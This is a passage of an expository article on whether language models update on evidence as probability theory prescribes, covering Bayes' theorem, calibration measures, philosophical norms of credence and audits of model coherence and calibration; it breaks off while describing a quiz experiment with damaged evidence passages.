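# Do language models update on evidence as probability theory prescribes? The probability norm and the calibration norm

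## What the two norms ask, and how a model's confidence is measured

A language model is a computer program that predicts text one fragment at a time. People now use these models to weigh evidence, for example to estimate from test results how likely a diagnosis is. Judging how well a model does this requires a standard for how confident a reasoner should be. Two standards are in common use, and a reasoner can satisfy either one and fail the other. Under the probability norm, degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability and change with evidence in proportion to its strength. Under the calibration norm, confidence must match how often the reasoner is right, so about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence should be true.

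Both norms apply to credences, which are degrees of belief in propositions, written as numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Researchers can get such numbers from a language model and test them against either norm, even if one doubts that the model has credences.

### One test result, worked through

Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients have a certain disease. A doctor who knows nothing else about a patient gives the hypothesis "this patient has the disease" a credence of 0.02. This is the prior, the credence before a piece of evidence comes in. The patient then tests positive. The test is positive for 80% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and 4% of people without it, so its specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative, is 96%. The doctor wants the posterior, the credence after taking the result into account.

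Of 10,000 visitors, 200 have the disease, and 160 of those test positive. The other 9,800 are healthy, and 392 of them test positive too. So 160 of the 552 visitors who test positive have the disease, which gives a probability of about 0.29.

Bayes' theorem gives the same number without a head count, most conveniently in its odds form. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a positive test result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) notes, this equals the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity. The theorem then reads:

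posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or 1/49, and the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.04, or 20. The posterior odds are therefore 20/49, and converting back to a probability (odds divided by one plus odds) gives 20/69, which is again 0.29. Anyone who expected something nearer 0.8 has probably confused the probability of a positive result given the disease with the probability of the disease given a positive result. The encyclopedia entry attributes the related mistake of neglecting the base rate to a failure to distinguish the total evidence for a hypothesis from the increment that one new item adds. Here the positive result raises the probability of disease substantially, from 0.02 to 0.29, but the disease is still unlikely.

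On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence, and the statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, states the rule as initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. Both quantities are given here in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm. Alan Turing coined the name during the Second World War for use in a codebreaking procedure whose worksheets were printed in the town of Banbury. This account comes from *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) by Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. In decibans, the doctor starts at −16.9, adds 13.0 for the positive result, and ends at −3.9, which is a credence of 0.29.

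Suppose a second test of the same quality also comes out positive. The doctor adds another 13.0 decibans and reaches 9.1, a credence of 0.89. Adding the full amount again is valid only if the two results are independent, both among people who have the disease and among people who do not. If the doctor ran the same contaminated blood sample through the same machine twice, the second positive result would not justify adding another 13 decibans.

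### The probability norm

The norm has two parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls Probabilism and the Principle of Conditionalization. Most Bayesians accept both.

Probabilism governs credences at a single time. List the possibilities so that exactly one of them must hold. The credences in them must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the credence in any proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. A set of credences that meets these conditions is coherent. The doctor's credences before the test result look like this:

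| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.0160 | 0.0040 |
| No disease | 0.0392 | 0.9408 |

Conditionalization governs how probabilities change over time. When the doctor learns that the result is positive, the probability of every possibility with a negative result drops to zero. The doctor then divides the remaining two probabilities by their sum, 0.0552, so that they add up to 1. The probability of disease rises to 0.29, and the probability of no disease is now 0.71. The ratio between the two remaining possibilities stays the same, because a positive result is true in both and so gives no reason to favour either beyond what the prior already contained.

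Evidence is often less clear than a printed "positive". If the printout is smudged and the doctor is only 90% sure that it reads positive, a generalisation called Jeffrey conditioning applies. The posterior is the average of the two conditional credences, weighted by how sure the doctor now is of each reading: 0.9 × 0.290 + 0.1 × 0.004, or about 0.26.

The best-known argument for obeying these rules is about betting. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Together the bets cost $105 and return $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and there are Dutch book arguments for both conditionalization and Probabilism. Critics reply that a confident person may have good reasons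 not to bet, and that a sure loss of money is a practical fault and not obviously a fault in one's beliefs.

The probability norm leaves the prior largely open. A doctor who began at 0.5 would end at 0.95 on the same test result and would be just as coherent as the one who ended at 0.29. But if the two doctors agree on how the test behaves, both must multiply their prior odds by 20. Objective Bayesians, unlike subjective Bayesians, add further rules for priors.

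Evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, disconfirms it if it lowers that probability, and is irrelevant if it leaves the probability unchanged. Since posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, evidence confirms when the ratio is above 1, disconfirms when it is below 1, and is irrelevant when it is exactly 1 (as long as the prior is neither 0 nor 1). A negative result in the clinic has a ratio of 0.20/0.96, about 0.21, so it disconfirms the disease and lowers the doctor's probability of disease from 0.02 to 0.004. The weekday of the laboratory test is irrelevant if sick and healthy patients are equally likely to be tested on that day. Of two items of evidence for the same hypothesis, the one with the higher ratio confirms it more strongly. In the encyclopedia's example, a heart attack always causes both severe chest pain and shortness of breath,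 but chest pain is the better evidence because it is much less common in general.

How much a credence has moved depends on the scale. Good argues against measuring support by the difference between posterior and prior. A shift from 0.5 to 0.75 and a shift from 0.75 to 1 both cover 25 percentage points, but the first takes 4.8 decibans of evidence and the second would take infinitely many. Similarly, the clinic's positive result carries 13 decibans whatever the prior, but it moves a prior of 0.02 by 27 points, a prior of 0.5 by 45 points and a prior of 0.9 by 9 points. An experimenter who records only percentage points could easily mistake a correct update near 0 or 1 for one that is too small.

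### The calibration norm and its scores

Calibration is a property of a set of claims. A single answer given with 0.8 confidence is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.8 was the wrong confidence. Among a hundred such answers, about eighty should be right. Calibration therefore depends on the set of questions, and a reasoner may be well calibrated on trivia but badly calibrated on law.

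The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups answers with similar confidence, finds the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by group size. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and three are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

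The Brier score is calculated without grouping the answers. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. The four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The three right answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each, and the two wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 2.05, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.205.

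In the next example, the ten answers are the same, seven right and three wrong, and only the model's confidence in them changes. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This measures discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones.

| Confidence attached to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | Discrimination |
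|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five (four right), 0.6 on five (three right) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 on all ten | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 on the seven right, 0.4 on the three wrong | 0.40 | 0.160 | 1.00 |

Giving every answer a confidence of 0.7 achieves a perfect ECE but doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Giving every right answer 0.6 and every wrong one 0.4 has by far the worst ECE, yet it separates the two kinds perfectly and has the best Brier score. When all answers in a group share the same confidence, as they do here, the Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration gap and the mixture of right and wrong answers within each group, measured as accuracy times one minus accuracy. The sum is 0 + 0.21 for the constant 0.7 and 0.16 + 0 for the 0.6/0.4 pattern.

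ECE also depends on how one groups the answers. Merging all ten answers of the 0.6/0.4 pattern into one group cuts its ECE from 0.40 to 0.16, because the merged group has an average confidence of 0.54 and an accuracy of 0.70. Small groups also produce gaps by chance. Five answers given at 90% confidence can't be exactly 90% right, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of at least 0.1 in that group.

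The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. If that probability is p and the report is q, the expected squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p) and is smallest when q equals p. Absolute error is not proper. When p is 0.7, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4q, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by exaggerating and reporting 1.

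Squared error also gives an argument for the probability norm that does not depend on betting. For the person above, whose credences in a proposition and its negation are 0.75 and 0.30, the squared errors add up to 0.1525 if the proposition is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Lowering both credences by 0.025, so that they sum to 1, reduces these totals to 0.15125 and 1.05125, so the coherent pair is more accurate in both cases. The accuracy-dominance argument for Probabilism uses the general result that incoherent credences always have some alternative that is more accurate, whatever turns out to be true.

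### Williamson's calibration norm

Philosophers also use the word "calibration" for a different requirement, and the leading version is that of Jon Williamson of the University of Kent. Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, builds his account of rational belief on three principles:

- Probability: an agent's credences should be representable by probabilities.
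- Calibration: empirical evidence should constrain them appropriately. If all you know is that rain follows days like today between 70% and 80% of the time, your credence in rain tomorrow should lie between 0.7 and 0.8.
- Equivocation: within those limits, credences should be as middling as possible, which in this example means 0.7.

Williamson states the second principle exactly in *Calibration for Epistemic Causality* (2019), where he calls it Chance Calibration. A chance is an objective, physical probability. If, according to the agent's evidence, the true chances lie within some set, then the agent's credences should lie within that set or be a weighted average of its members. The rule is closely related to David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which someone who knows that the chance of an event is x should normally believe in the event to degree x.

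Machine-learning researchers compare confidence with what actually happens, whereas Williamson's norm requires it to match what the agent's evidence indicates about chances. When the evidence is misleading, a credence can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the clinic's figure of 2% is wrong and 10% of its visitors have the disease. The doctor, who takes the published figure for granted, starts at 0.02 and moves to 0.29 after each positive result. The doctor has satisfied Williamson's norm and conditionalized correctly. But 69% of the patients with positive results turn out to have the disease, so a credence of 0.29 is badly calibrated in the frequency sense. A colleague who misread the leaflet as saying 10% would match the frequencies by luck but breach Williamson's norm.

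In the 2019 paper, Williamson takes no stance on whether evidence has to be true. In his 2009 article, an agent's evidence is whatever she takes for granted. Oliveira (2010), reviewing Williamson's book *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism*, finds it striking that this includes things she grants without justification. On that definition, the doctor's case stands, because a false figure counts as evidence if the doctor takes it for granted. If only truths are evidence, the doctor had no evidence about the prevalence.

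Williamson's probability norm is also narrower than the one described above, because it covers only the axioms. He does not accept conditionalization as a general rule. He holds that an agent should instead recalculate her credences from her total evidence each time, choosing the most equivocal distribution that the evidence allows. The two methods often give the same result. For example, someone who knows only that a die has six faces, and then learns that it landed on an even number, gives each even face 1/3 by either method.

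The methods can give different results when the evidence is not itself one of the events under consideration. In a well-known puzzle, a soldier named Judy Benjamin is lost in a region with four zones, two red and two blue, and gives each zone a credence of 0.25. She then learns that, if she is in red territory, the probability that she is in the first red zone is 3/4. Williamson's method gives about 0.351 and 0.117 for the red zones and 0.266 for each blue one. Her credence in being in red territory falls from 0.5 to 0.468, although nothing she learned seems to bear on whether she is in red or blue territory. Critics count this against his method. Williamson replies that they assume old credences should be preserved, which is the point in dispute. Departing from conditionalization violates the full probability norm, but it does not necessarily violate Williamson's.

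### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Before anyone can apply either norm to a language model, they need a number from it. There are three common ways to get one.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. The model may add a statement such as "I am 90% confident" to its answer, or give a probability between 0 and 100% when asked for one. Researchers call this verbalized confidence. It works with any model one can talk to, but the stated number is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches how the model otherwise behaves.

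One can also measure confidence using the probabilities from which the model generates its text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If a multiple-choice question is answered with a single letter, the probability of the letter B is a natural measure of confidence in answer B. This is harder for open questions, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.2. These probabilities add up to 0.9, so the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in the answer.

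Repeated sampling avoids that problem. A researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and groups the replies by meaning. If 35 of 50 replies amount to Paris, 10 to Rome and 5 to Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 0.70. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure semantic confidence. The method needs many runs for every question and cannot measure very small probabilities, since with 50 samples the lowest share above zero is 0.02.

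To study updating, an experimenter measures the model's confidence before and after it sees the evidence, then compares the change in log-odds with the weight of that evidence. If a model goes from 0.02 to 0.10 on the clinic's positive result, it has moved 7.4 decibans, but the test's error rates warrant 13.0, so by that standard it has underreacted.

### Why next-token training favours calibration

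A base model has been through pretraining only, in which it learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its training loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and this log loss is a proper scoring rule. If a certain token follows some kind of context 70% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611 (in natural logarithms, treating all other tokens as one alternative), compared with 0.639 at 0.8 and 0.765 at 0.9. Training therefore pushes token probabilities towards frequencies, and there is a good deal of evidence that base models' token probabilities are calibrated.

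Whether the calibration carries over to the meaning of whole answers is less obvious, since pretraining never scores meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues, a group at Apple, propose a mechanism by which it could. If a base model's semantic confidence is 70% on a set of questions where its most common answer is right only 60% of the time, a simple correction would lower its loss. Whenever confidence is 70%, the correction multiplies the probability of every string that expresses the most common answer by about 0.64 and then rescales. This is the same operation as multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio. It lowers confidence to 60% and reduces log loss by about 0.023 per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this type would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining leaves no easy improvements unused.

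The correction is easy only if the model can internally estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up at Paris. It needs this estimate because it writes its answer token by token, so to shift probability away from "Paris"-type answers it has to adjust its very first token. It does not need to estimate whether Paris is correct. Of the three steps in the argument, the researchers fully prove one, that calibration is equivalent to the absence of a useful correction. For the other two, they prove weaker, related claims.

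Their experiments fit the account well. In more than 650 evaluations, they tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, with 50 samples per question. They measured calibration with a variant of ECE that smooths over confidence levels instead of sorting answers into groups. Nearly all base models that answered immediately, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. They also trained small add-on modules to predict a model's answers from the question alone. Calibration tended to be good where this prediction was easy.

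Calibration often failed where the theory gives no reason to expect it. Models trained further to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The group compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained further on example answers with the same log loss were better calibrated than a version that then went through direct preference optimization. That method trains on people's choices between answers and does not use a proper scoring rule for the answers themselves. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer also worsened calibration on mathematics, where base models became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right but appeared in only a weak plurality of the samples. One would expect this if the model cannot tell what answer its reasoning will reach before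 it has done the reasoning.

The argument from proper scoring gives a reason to expect calibration in base models that answer immediately, on questions that resemble their training data. Most people use models with further training, and increasingly models that reason at length. Nakkiran and colleagues do not rule out calibration in those models, but their argument gives no reason to expect it. They also leave verbalized confidence aside. Log loss gives little reason to expect calibration there, because pretraining rewards a base model for writing "90% sure" where human writers would, whether or not those writers were right 90% of the time.

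## Calibrated answers that contradict each other, and coherent answers that are wrong

The doctor who trusted a wrong figure for the disease's prevalence applied Bayes' theorem correctly but was still badly calibrated. Wrong likelihoods can also cause bad calibration. Suppose a hypothesis H is true half the time, and a clue appears in 60% of cases where H is true and 40% of cases where H is false. The clue's likelihood ratio is 1.5, or 1.8 decibans, so a prior of 0.5 should rise to 0.6 when the clue appears and fall to 0.4 when it doesn't.

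A forecaster might instead think the two figures are 90% and 10%. The likelihood ratio would then be 9, and Bayes' theorem would give 0.9 with the clue and 0.1 without it, which is exactly what the forecaster reports. But H is true in only 60% of the cases where the forecaster reports 0.9, and the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. A colleague who ignores the clue and always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25.

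| Reports with and without the clue | ECE | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (exact Bayes, wrong figures) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (clue ignored) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (exact Bayes, right figures) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The colleague breaks the probability norm only if he knows that the clue bears on H. If he believes the clue appears equally often whether H is true or false, 0.5 is the right posterior given his own probabilities, and he satisfies both norms while learning nothing. The overconfident forecaster's reports carry information about H, so they can be corrected in a way that a constant 0.5 cannot. Anyone with the track record can read each 0.9 as 0.6 and each 0.1 as 0.4, and get the best score in the table.

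### Contradictions that calibration allows

The probability norm also requires the answers to related questions to be consistent. Suppose a program sorts a company's support tickets, half of which ask for a refund. It answers "Does this ticket ask for a refund?" with a probability of 1 for every refund ticket and 0 for every other ticket, so it is always right. It answers "Does this ticket ask for something else?" with 0.5 every time, which is also calibrated because half the tickets do ask for something else. The two answers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.5 on every refund ticket and 0.5 on every other ticket. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) uses this pattern of answers to show that a predictor can be calibrated on each question and incoherent on every case.

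Calibrated answers are coherent on average, as Kato proves in a short lemma. If the answers to a question are calibrated, their average equals the share of cases in which the true answer is yes. Shares counted over the same cases always obey the laws of probability. For example, the share of refund tickets and the share of other tickets add up to 1, so the average answers to those two questions must also add up to 1, as they do here (0.5 and 0.5).

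If a program's answers are still incoherent after averaging, they must therefore be miscalibrated, and we can detect this without knowing the right answers. If its answers to both ticket questions averaged 0.8, the two averages would be wrong by a total of at least 0.6, though we couldn't tell from the answers alone which average was wrong.

A stricter kind of calibration does rule out the contradictions. It groups the tickets by the pair of answers they received. All the tickets with answers 1 and 0.5 ask for a refund, so within that group the 0.5 is wrong by 0.5. If a predictor passes this test on every group, its answers equal the frequencies within each group, and those frequencies are always coherent. Researchers normally compute ECE on one answer at a time rather than on the pair.

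Coherence does not guarantee any degree of calibration. In another of Kato's examples, a predictor gives heads a probability of 0.3 and tails 0.7 on half the tosses of a fair coin, and the reverse on the other half, independently of how the coin lands. Its answers always sum to 1, but its calibration error is 0.2. A predictor that was certain of heads on a coin that only ever landed tails would also be coherent, and it would have the largest possible calibration error.

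### Audits of language models and of a decision model

Some companies now sell models that return probabilities instead of text. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions about a document with probabilities that other software can act on. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether these probabilities are consistent with each other. They used 100 pairs of sentences and 60 biomedical research questions with supporting passages. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, the first sentence of a pair could entail the second, contradict it, or do neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. In a tenth question, they asked which label applied.

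For comparison, they asked Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with publicly available parameters, the same questions with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They measured its confidence by the probability of its first token. For the questions about a label and its negation, they also used the probability it stated.

| | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
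| Average gap between 1 and the sum for a label and its negation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs (of 480) with a gap above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average sum over the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Jev comes closest to coherence on negation but is still not coherent. Its answers vary a little between identical requests, but that noise alone would produce a gap of only about 0.013, a fifth of the gap observed. On the 253 pairs where both systems gave the label a similar probability, the average gap was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's token probabilities, so Jev's lead does not come simply from extreme answers, which leave little room for a gap.

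Jev's sum of 1.14 is an error of calibration as well as of coherence, as Li and colleagues point out. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so a third of the statements of the form "the label is X" are true, but Jev's answers to all such statements averaged 0.380. Li and colleagues could measure this error without using any correct labels. An evaluation based on multiple-choice questions would have missed it, because Jev's probabilities always sum to 1 there.

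Qwen's stated probabilities have an average gap of 0.122 on negation, but gaps in opposite directions partly cancel, leaving an average excess of 0.054. Under Kato's lemma, only this excess counts against calibration.

Kato turned this kind of reasoning into a statistical test and ran it on four predictors, using one collection of news articles and one of encyclopedia entries. All seven tests in the final analysis showed some miscalibration. The proven minimum error, averaged over the questions, ranged from 0.029 for Jev on news to 0.194 for Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller Qwen model, on encyclopedia entries. The true errors may be larger, because the test cannot detect mistakes that leave the answers coherent.

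The Qwen figures come from one model without reasoning and one wording per question. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's answers to a question and its negation were almost perfectly consistent. They also cite an audit of Jev in which the inconsistencies between answers to a question and its negation were no larger than the changes produced by rewording a question, so some of the incoherence may be sensitivity to phrasing.

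One proposed explanation for sums above 1 is that a reasoner pulls every answer towards 0.5. In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths's *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* tested GPT-4 and three other models on 24 pairs of future events, such as a rainy day and a cold day. It asked for the probability of each event and of various combinations, then added and subtracted the answers in ways that must give zero if the answers are coherent. The results deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's do. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

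Zhu and Griffiths favour a model of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler, in which a person holds a coherent probability θ but can estimate it only by drawing a few mental samples and combining them with a prior centred on 0.5. With eight samples and a weak prior, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. The average answers for an event and its complement still sum to 1, but those for three exclusive labels that cover every possibility sum to 1.1. Each answer is a sound Bayesian inference, but together they are incoherent because the person applies the prior again for every question.

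Jev's answers fit this account only in part. Answers for single labels averaged 0.380 instead of the correct 0.333, and those for "one of the other two" averaged 0.624 instead of 0.667, so both were too close to 0.5. Answers for the negated statements, which describe the same events as "one of the other two", averaged 0.674 and did not shift towards 0.5. Qwen's token probabilities contradict the account because they were too low on all three forms of question.

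*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes the broadest claim that calibration and coherence do not always go together in language models. Another version of the work, *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, calls the set of tests CoherenceBench and also describes training a model to reduce incoherence. The main finding is that models give logically easier questions lower confidence 31% of the time, although their confidence estimates appear well calibrated.

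The 31% comes from one model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, on two-step questions such as "Who is the mayor of the town where this novelist was born?" The easier version gives the town and asks only for its mayor. Matta and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each version and measured the model's confidence as the share of replies that gave the most common answer. In 31% of cases, confidence was higher on the two-step version.

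They argue that this breaks the laws of probability, because anyone who gets the full question right must also get the second step right. This holds if the reasoner already accepts the answer to the first step. But someone who wrongly believes that the novelist was born in Paris, and who knows the mayor of Paris, may be 95% confident in an answer to the full question. If that person then learns that the novelist was born in a small town in Normandy, they will be much less sure of the mayor's name, without being incoherent. The 31% therefore includes both real contradictions and sensible reactions to unexpected information, in unknown proportions. Confidences estimated as shares of 16 replies are also noisy enough that two similar ones can appear in the wrong order.

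Another of their tests gives much clearer evidence of incoherence. They again drew 16 replies to each of 1,500 factual questions, then asked the model how likely each reply was to be correct. At most one of several different answers to a question can be correct, so the model's confidence in them should add up to no more than 1. The total differed from 1 by about 5 on average, because the model was nearly certain of almost every answer it rated.

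The good calibration that is supposed to accompany these contradictions is harder to find. Matta and colleagues measured calibration with a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging, then takes the square root. The error was 0.778 for stated confidences and 0.251 for sampled ones. A model with these figures fails both norms. Coherence also sometimes improved along with calibration. With step-by-step reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212 and its violations of the rule for multiplying probabilities from 0.244 to 0.144, though its sensitivity to paraphrase hardly changed.

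### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician A. P. Dawid (1982) proved a theorem that seems to connect the two norms. A coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run, because the forecaster judges the future by the same probabilities that produce the forecasts. Someone who thinks H is true in 90% of the cases with the clue will expect H to be true in 90% of the cases where they report 0.9.

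The theorem concerns the calibration that forecasters expect of themselves, and their expectations can be wrong. Suppose the overconfident forecaster has said 0.9 a hundred times and H was true in 60 of those cases. By the forecaster's own figures, the probability of a record that poor is about 3 in a quadrillion. But if the forecaster is certain of those figures, no record can change them, because conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains more generally that a coherent Bayesian must be certain of its own prior over possible sequences of outcomes, so it may learn something about the sequence from its miscalibration but can never change its method of inference in response.

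The forecaster does much better with a less dogmatic prior, such as a credence of 0.99 in the figures 90% and 10% and 0.01 in the correct figures, 60% and 40%. Each case in which the clue and H agree is then 1.8 decibans of evidence against the correct figures, and each case in which they disagree is 6.0 decibans for them. Thirty typical cases include 18 agreements and 12 disagreements, for a net of about 41 decibans in favor of the correct figures. The forecaster's credence in them rises from 0.01 to 0.99, and its reports move close to 0.6 and 0.4. The forecaster has become calibrated by conditionalizing, but only because it gave the correct figures some credence from the start.

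No prior guarantees calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence of outcomes, as David Oakes pointed out in a 1985 note, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Whatever rule a forecaster follows, the forecasts will be miscalibrated if it rains on every day with a forecast of 0.5 or less and on no other day. The forecaster will have given this weather a probability of zero, or close to it, but it is logically possible.

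The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, concluded that calibration is a poor goal in itself. All coherent forecasters are sure they will be calibrated in the long run, however much they disagree, so the goal gives none of them a reason to prefer another's opinion. He found the goal harmful in the short run because it rewards forecasters for hiding what they know.

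Suppose the clue example has ten cases, five with the clue and five without. If a forecaster knows the right probabilities and reports them, the answers form two groups of five, and chance alone produces an expected squared calibration gap of 0.24/5 = 0.048. If the same forecaster says 0.5 every time, the answers form one group of ten, and the expected squared gap is only 0.024. The forecaster can therefore expect a better calibration score by ignoring the clue, but a better Brier score by reporting honestly (0.24 against 0.25, where lower is better). Seidenfeld objects to calibration as a goal, but an outsider can still use a long record to find out that events someone gives a probability of 0.9 happen only 60% of the time.

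### Arguments from accuracy

Accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth on each question, is another way to get from one norm to the other. Bruno de Finetti proved the result behind the accuracy-dominance argument for squared error. James Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) extended it to a wider class of measures and used it to defend the probability axioms. If someone has credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation, the squared errors total 0.52 whichever of the two is true, compared with 0.50 for the coherent pair 0.5 and 0.5.

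The result shows that for each incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate, but many other coherent sets are less accurate. For example, if a claim of some kind is true 60% of the time, the forecaster who says 0.9 and 0.1 is coherent but has an average total error of 0.66, compared with 0.52 for the person who says 0.6 and 0.6.

The argument also depends on how one measures inaccuracy. Under absolute error, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have the same total error as 0.5 and 0.5, namely 1. With three exclusive labels, giving each a credence of 0 produces a total error of 1 whichever label applies, while the coherent credences of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 produce a total of 4/3. Joyce's conditions exclude measures like this, so anyone who rejects his conditions can resist the conclusion.

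Better accuracy doesn't always bring better calibration, either. Kato notes that replacing incoherent answers with the nearest coherent ones never worsens the Brier score but can raise the calibration error. For example, the ticket-sorting program's answers of 1 and 0.5 on a refund ticket become 0.75 and 0.25, and its answers of 0 and 0.5 on any other ticket become 0.25 and 0.75. The squared error over the two questions falls from 0.25 to 0.125 per ticket. But the answers, which were perfectly calibrated on each question, are now off by 0.25, because every ticket with a 0.75 for "refund" is a refund ticket.

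De Finetti's and Joyce's arguments concern credences held at one time. In *Justifying Conditionalization* (2006), Hilary Greaves and David Wallace give an accuracy argument for updating by conditionalization. Before any evidence comes in, an agent can compare plans for what credence to adopt after each thing it might learn. Greaves and Wallace prove that if the agent measures accuracy with a proper scoring rule, the plan with the best expected accuracy is to conditionalize. Under such a rule, the agent expects the best score in cases with the clue if it reports its current credence in H given the clue. The same reasoning applies to cases without the clue, so conditionalizing has the best expected score overall.

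The agent calculates these expectations from its own credences. For the overconfident forecaster, the plans compare as follows:

| Reports with and without the clue | Brier score the forecaster expects | Brier score in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster is right that conditionalizing would be the best plan if the figures were 90% and 10%. But they are 60% and 40%, so it is the worst of the three plans, worse even than ignoring the clue. Greaves and Wallace's proof also assumes that the agent can list beforehand everything it might learn and will recognise which of those things it has learned. A printed test result easily meets that condition, but a long document with several weak and overlapping clues may not.

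## Quiz questions with sound, false, lucky and irrelevant evidence

Ordinary text rarely comes with error rates. If someone asks a language model which organelles animal cells use to turn food into energy and pastes in a paragraph from a website, the model has to estimate how reliable the paragraph is. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two language models quiz questions with passages of very different quality and compared the answers with both norms. They wanted to find out whether language models have knowledge, which philosophers traditionally analyse as justified true belief, and they measured belief by the models' confidence.

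The models were GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, in versions from January and May 2024. Both are old, so tests of 2026 models on biological hypotheses are a better guide to current systems. The experiment is still useful because the same answers sometimes do well by one norm and badly by the other, and the published figures are detailed enough to show why.

### The questions and the passages

The questions came from three public datasets: SciQ (school science), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and GSM8K (grade-school math word problems). Each question comes with material that supports the right answer, which Kim and colleagues call golden evidence. For GSM8K, this is a worked solution. They prompted language models to produce damaged versions of the golden evidence, so that the same question could appear with good or bad support.

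| Evidence | How Kim and colleagues made it | Example for the question about organelles |
|---|---|---|
| Sound ("golden") | The original supporting text | Animals use mitochondria |
| Incomplete | About half the sentences removed | An animal that needs energy eats food |
| Contradictory | The original plus conflicting versions of half its sentences | Animals use mitochondria, which is why they use chloroplasts |
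| False ("conflicting") | Every sentence replaced by one that conflicts with it | Animals use chloroplasts |
| Lucky ("coincidental") | The right answer, reached by a guess or a vague memory | A conversation made someone think of mitochondria |
| Irrelevant | The supporting text of another question in the same collection | A flat tyre changes shape |

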